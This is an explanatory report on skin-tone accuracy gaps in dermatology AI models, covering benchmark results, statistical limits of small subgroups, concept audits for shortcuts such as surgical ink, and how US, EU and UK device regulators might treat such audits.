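Measured accuracy gaps between light and dark skin range from almost nothing to very large, and two 2026 tests of GPT-5.2 differ on which group fares worse. Most tests include too few cancers on dark skin to measure the gap precisely. A concept audit can find one possible cause, a shortcut that affects one group more than another, but it doesn't measure the gap.

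### How researchers label skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale runs from type I, which burns most easily, to type VI. Doctors assign a type by asking how a patient's skin burns and tans, but researchers often use the types as labels for skin colour, usually grouping them as I–II, III–IV and V–VI. The Monk scale has ten shades, and a rater picks the one that best matches the skin.

*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared both scales with colorimeter readings from 1,329 patches of skin on 64 patients. A colorimeter measures colour at the skin's surface. Monk ratings followed the measured colour somewhat better than Fitzpatrick types did, although neither scale sorted the measurements into clearly separate groups. Two people rating the same skin in person agreed well on the Monk shade, with a weighted kappa of 0.75.

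A fairness test that recorded only Fitzpatrick types would have understated the skin-tone gaps in a melanoma classifier's scores. All the lesions tested were benign, so a higher score meant a greater risk of a false alarm. Scores differed little between Fitzpatrick types, except for type VI. They differed more between distant Monk shades, and shades 8 and 9 had the highest average scores.

### The 2022 benchmark

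*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known measurement. It introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results. DDI contains 208 images of skin types I–II (49 cancers), 241 of types III–IV (74 cancers) and 207 of types V–VI (48 cancers).

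The DDI study tested three classifiers, including DeepDerm, and found that they performed poorly on DDI images, particularly those of dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists also did worse on those two groups of images. Fine-tuning the classifiers on DDI closed the gap between light and dark skin in the study, which suggests that the original training data at least partly caused it. But all the photographs came from Stanford's clinics, so the result doesn't show that the gap would also close elsewhere.

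### What tests from 2025 and 2026 found

Newer studies have mostly tested general-purpose models that accept images and text. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested GPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy results. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. An answer earned three points if the correct diagnosis came first, two if second, one if third and none if it was missing.

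*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used dermoscopy images of 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone classes. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled results by skin type from six studies of skin-lesion classifiers.

| Study | Model | Measure | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
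|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Accuracy for melanoma | 71% (62–78%) | 42% (30–54%) |
| Bhagwat and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 | Average score for cancers, 0 to 3 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Bhagwat and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average score for cancers, 0 to 3 | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| Frederickson and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Share of cancers called malignant | 42% (34–50%) | 81% (72–88%) |
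| Tjiu and Lu | Six studies | AUC | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The first three rows compare types I–II with types V–VI, and the last compares types I–III with types IV–VI. The row for Frederickson and colleagues combines their three lightest classes into one group and their two darkest into another, a grouping they did not use.

In Frederickson and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 had much higher sensitivity on darker skin. It called 70 of 86 cancers (81%) malignant in the two darkest classes, compared with 60 of 144 (42%) in the three lightest. Its specificity was lower on darker skin, at 50% against 59%. The paper reports consistent performance across skin tones based on F1 scores, which did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The grouping used here was chosen after seeing the results, so the size of the sensitivity difference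 needs confirming on new images. When the model could list three diagnoses, the sensitivity gap narrowed to 92% against 84%.

On DDI, ChatGPT 5.2 did worse on cancers in dark skin. The two studies may conflict partly because they required different answers. Frederickson and colleagues gave credit for calling a lesion malignant, whereas Bhagwat and colleagues required the right disease. If DDI's cancers on dark skin include more rare types, a model would score lower on them even if skin tone made no difference. Bhagwat and colleagues say future work should identify which diagnoses contribute to the gap.

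The DDI gap also didn't extend to benign lesions. ChatGPT's average score on these was 1.02 for types V–VI and 0.78 for types I–II, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Naming the correct skin type in the prompt didn't clearly help either model.

Other studies report smaller gaps or none. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a 0.10 difference in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model. Dowie's review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), describes a commercial system that was 86.5% accurate on 163 images of skin types IV–VI. Only 11% of those images showed cancer, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the system detects cancer.

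Even the pooled gap of 0.07 in AUC may not be due to skin tone alone. Tjiu and Lu also found an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone images. If more of the images of dark skin came from smartphones, the setting could account for some of the gap.

### Why 20 cancers are too few

Suppose a model detects 16 of 20 cancers on dark skin and 160 of 200 on light skin. Sensitivity is 80% in both groups, but the first figure is far less certain. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

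[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cancers and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 58% to 92% for 16 of 20, and from 74% to 85% for 160 of 200. The model could therefore be much worse on dark skin, or better, despite the identical percentages.

A visible gap can be just as uncertain. If the model had found 13 of the 20 cancers on dark skin, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 37. Adding more patients with light skin would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 cancers on dark skin.

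For the GPT-4o study, Dowie quotes a melanoma sensitivity of 100% (interval 57–100%) for skin types I–II, 29% (8–64%) for types III–IV and 43% (16–75%) for types V–VI. Those figures match 5 of 5, 2 of 7 and 3 of 7 melanomas. The gap in overall accuracy is better supported than the gaps in sensitivity, because the two intervals for accuracy don't overlap.

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% with 80% power would take about 250 cancers in each group. DDI has 48 cancers on the darkest skin. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested consumer apps on 102 DDI images in total, so it could have detected only a very large gap.

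### How wrong skin-tone labels change the gap

Many datasets lack skin types recorded in person, so someone has to estimate them from the images. Weir and colleagues had online volunteers do this from dermoscopy images, and the volunteers matched the in-person type 55.8% of the time. Their accuracy was highest for type VI (79.6%) and lowest for type IV (36.1%). Lighting also affected the ratings. Raters using photographs taken in white light chose Monk shades averaging 0.7 lower (lighter) than those chosen in person.

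Random errors make a gap look smaller. If *e*₁ is the share of the "light" group that actually has dark skin, and *e*₂ is the share of the "dark" group that actually has light skin, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂)

If the true gap is 20 points and 15% of the skin-type labels in each group are wrong, a study would measure a gap of 14 points. Leaving out the middle skin types reduces these errors, because raters confuse neighbouring types more easily than distant ones.

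The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to whether the model finds the cancer. A dim photograph could break that assumption by both making skin look darker and hiding the lesion. Dim photographs of light skin would then end up in the "dark" group, and the gap would look larger than it is.

### Five possible causes

Fine-tuning on DDI closed the gap, which suggests that the cause was too few training images of dark skin. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (Aggarwal, 2021) tested whether a gap would remain if models trained on equal numbers of images of light and dark skin. Dowie reports that it did, with melanoma accuracy of 60% on light skin and 53% on dark skin. Each set had only 150 images, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

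A model's sensitivity can differ between skin-tone groups because the groups have different diseases. Suppose a model finds 90% of common skin cancers and 50% of rare ones, whatever the skin tone. If rare types make up 10% of cancers in the light group and 50% in the dark group, sensitivity will be 86% and 70%, respectively. Comparing the groups within each disease would show no gap. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) applies similar reasoning to gaps between clinical settings, using 2,500 cases from Stanford.

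Body site can vary along with disease. Melanomas on the palms, soles and nails make up a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, note that most general rules for reading dermoscopy images are meant for skin on other parts of the body.

*Image quality.* Lighting that suits light skin may hide detail on dark skin. A lesion may also stand out less against dark skin even in a good photograph, and changing the camera would not fully remove that difference.

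If dermatologists labelled the training images by eye, and they make more mistakes on dark skin, a model will learn those mistakes. Testing the model against labels made the same way could hide the gap, which is why DDI's biopsy results matter.

A model's shortcuts can vary by skin tone. For example, if doctors had marked most of the malignant lesions on dark skin with ink, but few of those on light skin, a model could learn to rely on ink to predict malignancy mainly on dark skin.

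| Cause | How to test for it | What a concept audit can show |
|---|---|---|
| Few training images | Retrain with more images of the group | At most, that the model encodes a medical sign poorly in that group |
| Different diseases | Compare groups within each disease | Little, unless the auditor also separates the diseases |
| Image quality | Match images for lighting and sharpness | Whether brightness or sharpness affects the output |
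| Wrong diagnoses | Check against biopsy results | Nothing, if the audit relies on the same labels |
| Shortcuts that vary by group | Add or remove the cue in each group | Which cue matters, and for whom |

A skin-tone gap can have several causes at once. Pham and colleagues say the published evidence often can't separate the effects of pigmentation, the mix of lesions, body site, image capture and sampling.

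### Examples in the prompt can create a gap

In-context learning adapts a multimodal model to a task by putting a few images with correct answers in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects patient groups differently. It evaluated GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on skin cancer, using DDI images of skin types I–II and V–VI, and on pneumothorax, using CheXpert images.

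The models' predictions followed the disease rates in the examples. When the researchers made cancer more common among the examples from one skin-type group, the models predicted more cancer for new patients in that group. The difference in average predictions between skin-type groups reached about 30 percentage points, compared with about 10 between men and women on chest X-rays. This may be because the models were much better at recognising skin type than at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray.

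The researchers then gave both groups the same cancer rate. Without examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often in both. With examples, it did so roughly 10 percentage points more often for types V–VI. Gemini's gap was about 20 points without examples and slightly smaller with them.

GPT-4o's F1 score rose for skin types V–VI and fell for types I–II as the number of examples grew. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both equally, so choosing examples from the group that needs help wouldn't have prevented the trade-off.

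The evidence is stronger for a change in behaviour than for the exact size of the gap. The skin test set had 104 images, a quarter of them malignant. With about 13 cancers per group, a few changed answers could move the F1 score considerably. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

Outside medicine, *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) found that examples showing one gender shifted six models' captions and pronoun predictions towards that gender. In GPT-4o's F1 scores on skin images, by contrast, the content of the examples did not determine the direction of the bias.

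### An audit finds ink that matters for one group

BiasICL measured a change but couldn't explain it, because the companies don't give outsiders access to their models' activations. Janizek and colleagues, whose team overlaps with BiasICL's, therefore looked for an open model with the same behaviour. They found that OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct also improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin when they added examples.

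Visual Concept Ranking, which tests a model against thousands of words, was run separately for each skin-type group, with and without examples in the prompt. "Tattoo" or "purpura", which actually picked out surgical ink, was among the leading concepts in every combination except light skin with examples.

This gave the team a specific prediction, which they tested by adding purple dots to Gemini-generated images of plain skin, as described earlier. The prompt with examples contained 4 malignant and 12 benign lesions, balanced between light and dark skin.

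| Skin type | Effect of ink without examples | Effect of ink with examples |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | Raised the malignancy score | No clear effect |
| V–VI | Raised the malignancy score | Raised the malignancy score |

The result matched the prediction in all four cases, which is good evidence that a concept audit can find a shortcut whose effect depends on both skin tone and the prompt. An audit that pooled all patients could have missed the difference.

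The test backgrounds were generated, though, and generators don't always represent dark skin accurately, so the light and dark images may have differed in texture or lighting as well as tone. The test also used ten altered copies of each image, which add less information than images from ten different patients would. Because the images showed no lesions, the test can't show how often ink would change a real diagnosis.

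It also does not show that ink caused the performance gap. Testing that would require removing the ink from real DDI images and checking whether the gap shrank. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example images may have contained ink more often for one skin type than the other, but did not test this.

The audit also found that a larger OpenFlamingo model gave lower malignancy scores to images of faces and necks than to images of plain skin. The follow-up test used only light skin, so it is unclear whether the effect is the same for dark skin. Even if it is, it could produce a skin-tone gap if people with light and dark skin tend to have lesions on different parts of the body.

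### Shortcut groups need a known attribute

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for image regions that link a model's mistakes to a patient attribute. Their method compares saliency maps from three networks:

- the audited model
- a reference model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated
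- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself, such as sex

The method divides each map into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It then asks whether the audited model and the attribute model focus on the same squares for reasons that the reference model can't explain. With *A* for the audited model's ranks, *S* for the attribute model's and *B* for the reference model's, the score is the partial correlation

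[*r*(*A*,*S*) − *r*(*A*,*B*)*r*(*S*,*B*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*A*,*B*)²)(1 − *r*(*S*,*B*)²)]

Suppose the audited map correlates at 0.8 with the reference map and 0.4 with the attribute map, and the reference and attribute maps correlate at 0.5 with each other. The numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the overlap gives no sign of a shortcut. If the audited and attribute maps correlated at 0.7 instead, with the other correlations unchanged, the score would be 0.58, which would be suspicious.

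A matching score measures agreement with the reference model. The method finds which squares contribute to each score and groups images with similar patterns. An auditor can then look at typical images from the groups with the most errors.

Achara and colleagues tested this on CheXpert by training models to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which 90% of the positive images were of women. The largest difference in accuracy between any two combinations of sex and diagnosis was 37 to 41 percentage points, compared with 10 to 12 for models trained on balanced data. The regions linked to the shortcut were around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those linked to the task were over the lungs.

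The groups also helped to locate errors in all five datasets tested. When each group's error rate on half of the test images was used to rank the other half by risk, the riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors.

As a further check, they weakened the audited model's features in shortcut regions and strengthened those in task regions. On CheXpert, this cut the gap by 12.8 points in a vision transformer but by only 0.1 in a ResNet-50. The maps evidently marked something the transformer relied on, but there is much weaker evidence that they did so for the ResNet.

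None of these experiments concerned skin tone. The skin-lesion experiment used ISIC 2019 and treated image source as the attribute. Suppressing shortcut regions alone did not reliably reduce the gap, and the researchers note that differences in colour, resolution or texture are hard to confine to one region. Skin tone would probably pose the same problem.

The method also needs labels for the attribute and enough data to train the other two networks. The balanced ISIC set had 4,742 images, with at least 992 for each combination of diagnosis and source. DDI has 48 cancers on dark skin, so it is far too small for this training.

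### Searching for weak groups without labels

Slice discovery looks for groups of images, called slices, on which a model does badly. Achara and colleagues describe methods that search using existing patient records, the model's errors, or similarities in its activations. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues searched for the chest drain problem without drain labels.

Slice discovery doesn't require skin-tone labels for every image in advance. If a method returned a slice with many missed cancers, people could label the skin tones in that slice and in a comparison group. But the images might share a body site or a camera instead of a skin tone, and people couldn't tell from the slice alone which of these caused the errors.

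Searching through many slices also produces false leads. If a model's true sensitivity were 80% in each of 100 separate slices of 20 cancers, about three slices would still show a sensitivity of 60% or less by chance. An auditor should therefore test any suspicious slice on new images before treating it as a subgroup failure.

Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to find an attribute to investigate, then using their own method to look for the image regions linked to it. That could reduce labelling at the start, but the second step would still need attribute labels and balanced training data.

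### Encoding skin tone does not prove unfairness

A model may recognise a patient's skin tone without performing worse for any group. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified skin type accurately without any examples, yet there was almost no difference in how often it predicted cancer for the two skin-type groups. Evidence that a model encodes skin tone is therefore a reason to check for unequal performance, but it doesn't replace that check.

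A model may need to use skin tone to recognise inflammation, because redness looks different on dark skin. Forcing the model to ignore skin tone could make it worse for the patients the change was meant to protect.

A model can also fail on dark skin without using skin tone as a cue. Suppose it looks only for an irregular pigment network, which is harder to see on dark skin, and finds 80% of melanomas on light skin but 60% on dark skin. An audit would correctly report that the model relies on a medical sign and not on ink or rulers, but the model would still miss 40% of melanomas on dark skin, compared with 20% on light skin.

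### What subgroup testing adds to an audit

Pooling patients can also hide a concept's effect on one group. If ink raises the logit by 1.0 on dark skin and has no effect on light skin, and 10% of the images show dark skin, the average effect is only 0.1. Auditors should therefore report concept effects for each group, as Janizek and colleagues did. With few images of dark skin, the estimates for that group will be uncertain too.

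Subgroup testing measures the outcome directly, whatever the cause. Auditors should report sensitivity and specificity separately, at the threshold doctors will use. For example, on dermoscopy images, GPT-5.2 found more cancers on darker skin but also raised more false alarms. Pham and colleagues recommend choosing the subgroups in advance, giving intervals for every estimate, and preferably measuring skin tone instead of inferring it.

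When a test finds a gap, a concept audit can help explain it. The auditor can compare cues such as ink across skin-tone groups, edit the most suspicious cue in real images and see whether the gap shrinks. If it doesn't, the next things to check are the mix of diseases, photo quality and the number of training images.

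## What do regulators expect, and would a concept audit meet it?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly ask for evidence of how well a device performs, and none of their general rules requires a concept audit. An audit could still support parts of an application, particularly those on bias and robustness, but it can't replace tests on real patients.

Much of what regulators have published about AI isn't binding. The table shows where the main texts stood in late 2026.

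| Text | Status | Binding on manufacturers? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and quality rules | In force | Yes |
| FDA special controls | In force for particular device types | Yes, for those types |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final, August 2025 | No |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | No |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | Discussion paper, August 2026 | No |
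| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but applies to medical devices only from August 2028 | Not yet |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | In force | Yes |
| International principles of good machine learning practice | Voluntary | No |

### US law and special controls

A manufacturer can bring a device to the US market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request covers a new type of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval covers the riskiest devices.

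When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls, which later devices of the same type must also meet. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two recent examples. One set of controls covers software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras and addresses risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The other covers software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that destroys tissue.

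Special controls are probably the easiest way for the FDA to make a concept test mandatory. For example, the agency could require manufacturers of melanoma classifiers to test the effect of surgical ink, without writing a rule for all medical AI.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in October 2026, recommends what manufacturers should submit. For fiscal 2026, the agency planned to finalise it only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027.

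The FDA describes shortcut learning in the draft without using the term. It warns that a model can learn features specific to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients, and gives the example of training photographs in which rulers appear beside the melanomas. It notes that the false link may be especially hard to find if the test data contain the same confounder.

Its main safeguard is independent test data, which the developers should not have access to. The data should generally come from sites that did not supply the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

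Testing at new hospitals should expose many shortcuts based on hospital markers or scanners, but it may not expose a reliance on chest drains. The detector in the earlier example finds 95% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 50% of those without. If 80% of the pneumothorax patients at each of three new hospitals had drains, its sensitivity would be about 86% at all three, and the consistent results would make it look reliable. At a fourth hospital that takes most of its X-rays before treatment, so that only 20% of cases have drains, sensitivity would fall to 59%.

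**Subgroups.** The FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors". A manufacturer could reasonably count drains among these factors and report sensitivity with and without them. This would reveal the problem in the example and require drain labels only for the test images. However, the FDA does not name drains in the draft or ask for a list of such cues.

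The FDA also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. It expects a subgroup to be large enough for a statistically powered test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. For other subgroups, it asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients. A submission could therefore follow the draft and still leave a wide margin of error for cancers on dark skin. If demographic information is missing, the manufacturer should explain why and describe how it has controlled the resulting risk.

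**Transparency.** Manufacturers should describe the training and test data, the model's known limitations and its performance in important subgroups. The FDA suggests a model card, a short standard summary, but does not require one. It also cautions that telling users about a serious risk may not adequately control it. If an audit showed that ink caused many false alarms, a warning in the manual might not be enough.

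The draft does not require a manufacturer to explain individual predictions or to test which concepts a model uses. The FDA says explanation tools may be valuable but warns that badly designed ones could seriously mislead users, so it recommends testing them with their intended users. That caution fits the evidence on concept audits, since some audits gave statistically significant results for models trained on shuffled labels.

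### Where an audit could fit in a US application

An audit based on edited images would fit best as a robustness test. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA recommends checking how well a model performs when its input changes in foreseeable ways, such as ink beside a mole or a drain on an X-ray. The result should be in terms that reviewers already use, such as the change in specificity at the threshold doctors will apply. A TCAV score of 0.8 would be much harder to interpret because it does not show whether any diagnosis would change.

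Edited images should stay out of the main performance study. The FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that represent the data the device will receive in practice, and an image with a drain pasted in doesn't meet that standard.

An audit could also support the risk assessment that manufacturers submit. If it found that a cue affected the model's output, the manufacturer could estimate how often the cue occurs and how much harm it might cause. Suppose ink appears beside 10% of benign lesions and turns 30% of the correct results for those lesions into false alarms. Among 1,000 benign lesions that the model would otherwise classify correctly, ink would cause about 30 false alarms. An audit could supply the 30% figure, but the manufacturer would need clinical data to learn how often doctors use ink.

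The draft's advice on study design applies equally to an audit. The FDA recommends finalizing the protocol and analysis plan before the study begins, describing the annotators' expertise and having them label independently. If a manufacturer used a vision-language model to label concepts, reviewers would probably want to know how often experts agreed with its labels. They would also need to know which version of the device the manufacturer had audited.

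### Skin cancer on darker skin

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a hand-held device that helps primary care doctors assess suspicious lesions for skin cancer. As a condition, it required the manufacturer to test the device further after release in patients representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the original studies.

This was a practical response to a shortage of cases, but it let the device go on sale before the answer was known. DermaSensor measures how light scatters in the skin rather than classifying photographs, so an auditor couldn't test it by editing images but could take readings from the same skin with and without ink.

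A concept audit would not have supplied the missing evidence, because measuring how many cancers a device misses requires patients with confirmed cancers. Detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity would take about 250 cancers per group, as estimated earlier. A clinic that saw five cancers a year on dark skin would need 50 years to collect that many, but 100 such clinics could do it in six months. Monitoring therefore works much better if clinics pool their results.

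### When the model changes

An audit covers one version of a model, but manufacturers may want to retrain the model after release. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how to get permission for such changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that specifies what it intends to change and how it will test the result. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

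Retraining can introduce a shortcut if a cue is more closely correlated with the diagnosis in the new images, as it might be if they all come from a single new hospital. A manufacturer could guard against this by including a concept test in the plan.

For example, the plan could reject any update whose specificity falls by more than five percentage points when ink is added. Suppose adding ink reduces the current version's specificity from 80% to 78% and an update's from 82% to 70%. The plan would reject the update, even though its specificity is higher than the current version's on images without ink.

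The FDA also recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, covering changes in patients, disease rates and input data. It generally does not require them to submit such a plan for a 510(k) device, but it can make monitoring a special control for a new device type or a condition of premarket approval. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions whichever route the device took to market.

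### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and does not mention AI. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, support this with a clinical evaluation and continue to collect evidence after release. Software must also give repeatable and reliable results. The regulation does not require manufacturers to show which image features a model uses.

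The AI Act adds more specific duties for high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which is normally the case for diagnostic software. These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Its amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

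Four of the act's duties are particularly relevant to an audit:

- **Data governance.** Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Providers must examine them for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination.
- **Accuracy.** The system must be suitably accurate and robust, and the instructions must state its accuracy.
- **Transparency.** Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
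- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and override it.

The duty to examine data for bias is the closest match to a concept audit, though it covers the images as well as the model. The MONET comparison that linked orange stickers to benign lesions is a good example. A provider could make such a comparison before training and remove the stickers, instead of looking for their effects afterwards.

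The act does not prescribe a method for making outputs interpretable. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving systems on its list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but that right does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Auditors who want to compare racial groups also need a legal basis for using sensitive data. Orrick explains that the amended act extends the legal basis for some processing to detect bias. This could make subgroup testing easier, but it doesn't supply missing records of skin tone.

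The AI Act's duties could still shrink before 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting specific requirements of the Act where the law for a type of product already gives equivalent protection. This could affect medical devices. A manufacturer planning an audit now should therefore comply with the Medical Device Regulation and treat the AI Act's duties as a guide to what may be required.

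### The United Kingdom and the international principles

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. These rules require safety and performance but no separate test of the concepts a model uses. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at an industry conference, officials from the US FDA and the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

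The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, issued its own version in 2025. Under the principles, developers should use representative data, keep training and test sets separate, give users clear information and monitor models after release. They should also assess how well people and the AI perform together, which an audit of the model alone cannot do.

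### Synthetic data as evidence

The FDA neither bans synthetic data nor accepts them automatically. In the draft guidance, it asks manufacturers to explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit their purpose. ScoreCard could help with that explanation, but it doesn't define passing scores.

For the reasons given earlier, a manufacturer could more easily justify using synthetic images to test whether a drain changes a model's score than to estimate the model's sensitivity.

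The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines clinical data as information about safety or performance that comes from using a device. Sources of this data include clinical investigations and monitoring after sale. Tests on generated images don't fit that definition easily, although a manufacturer could include them as technical testing.

The AI Act mentions synthetic data in connection with privacy. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider could use sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. This makes synthetic data an option to consider before using sensitive records, but it doesn't mean that a good result on synthetic patients proves a device is fair.

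In the UK, the MHRA's research data service has released synthetic patient records for research. These records are tables of health information, so their release is little guide to whether generated X-rays or skin photographs would count as evidence.

### Should regulators require concept audits?

The best argument for requiring concept audits is that ordinary performance tests can miss a serious fault that is easy to test for. The skin cancer network that lost 38 percentage points of specificity when doctors' ink was present had been approved as a medical device in Europe. Photographs of only 130 lesions were enough to find this fault. A compulsory ink test would cost little compared with a clinical study, and manufacturers could reuse the photographs to test later versions.

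An audit requirement could also help when developers refuse to share a model's weights, as some did with DeGrave's team. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to run the audit, or have an independent laboratory run it in confidence.

The main argument against requiring concept audits is that many methods aren't reliable enough to decide whether a product can be sold. In the melanoma study, for example, TCAV often failed to identify the concept that a control model had learned. Regulators would also need to choose the concepts, the layer and the pass mark, and there is no agreed basis for choosing any of them. An unreliable test could keep a good device off the market or give a bad one a certificate that doctors would trust.

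Manufacturers might also train their models to pass the audit. Teaching a model to ignore ink would improve it, but the model might learn to use another cue that the audit doesn't test, as happened in the Dartmouth knee study. A model that passes every concept test can also still miss cancers on dark skin.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already too demanding and that the 2026 amendments mainly delayed them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber was responding to an FDA discussion paper (2026) seeking views on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices. Its letter represents business interests and doesn't address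 concept audits, but the concern about delay would apply to any new test.

These objections apply much more strongly to a general requirement to submit TCAV scores than to a few tests of known cues. Regulators could require manufacturers of melanoma classifiers to report sensitivity and specificity on images with and without ink, and manufacturers of pneumothorax detectors to report them on images with and without drains. These tests would use real images wherever possible and produce figures reviewers already understand. The Chamber supports judging generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Regulators could use the same two criteria to decide which devices need these tests.

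For now, audits based on CAVs or automatic labels are better used as voluntary supporting evidence. Before making them compulsory, regulators would need to see different laboratories audit the same device and reach the same conclusion.

The final table matches regulators' main expectations, including those that aren't binding, with the evidence that could meet them.

| Expectation | What a concept audit can contribute | What must come from clinical testing or monitoring |
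|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the intended patients | Reasons to question a good overall figure | Sensitivity and specificity in real patients at the threshold doctors will use |
| Independent test data | A check for cues that training and test sites share | Images from new sites that developers have not seen |
| Subgroup performance | The effect of a cue in each group, and a possible cause of a gap | Enough confirmed cases in each group, with confidence intervals |
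| Examination of data for bias | Cues that are more common with one diagnosis | Records of where the images came from and which patients they show |
| Robustness | The change in output when a known cue appears or disappears | Results across real scanners, cameras and users |
| Transparency | Specific limitations to put in the instructions | Tests of whether users understand them |
| Human oversight | Situations in which a doctor should distrust the output | Studies of doctors working with and without the device |
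| Safe updates | A comparison of cue effects before and after retraining | A new performance test on representative patients |
| Monitoring after release | Cues to track and possible explanations for a decline | Missed diagnoses, false alarms, complaints and injuries |
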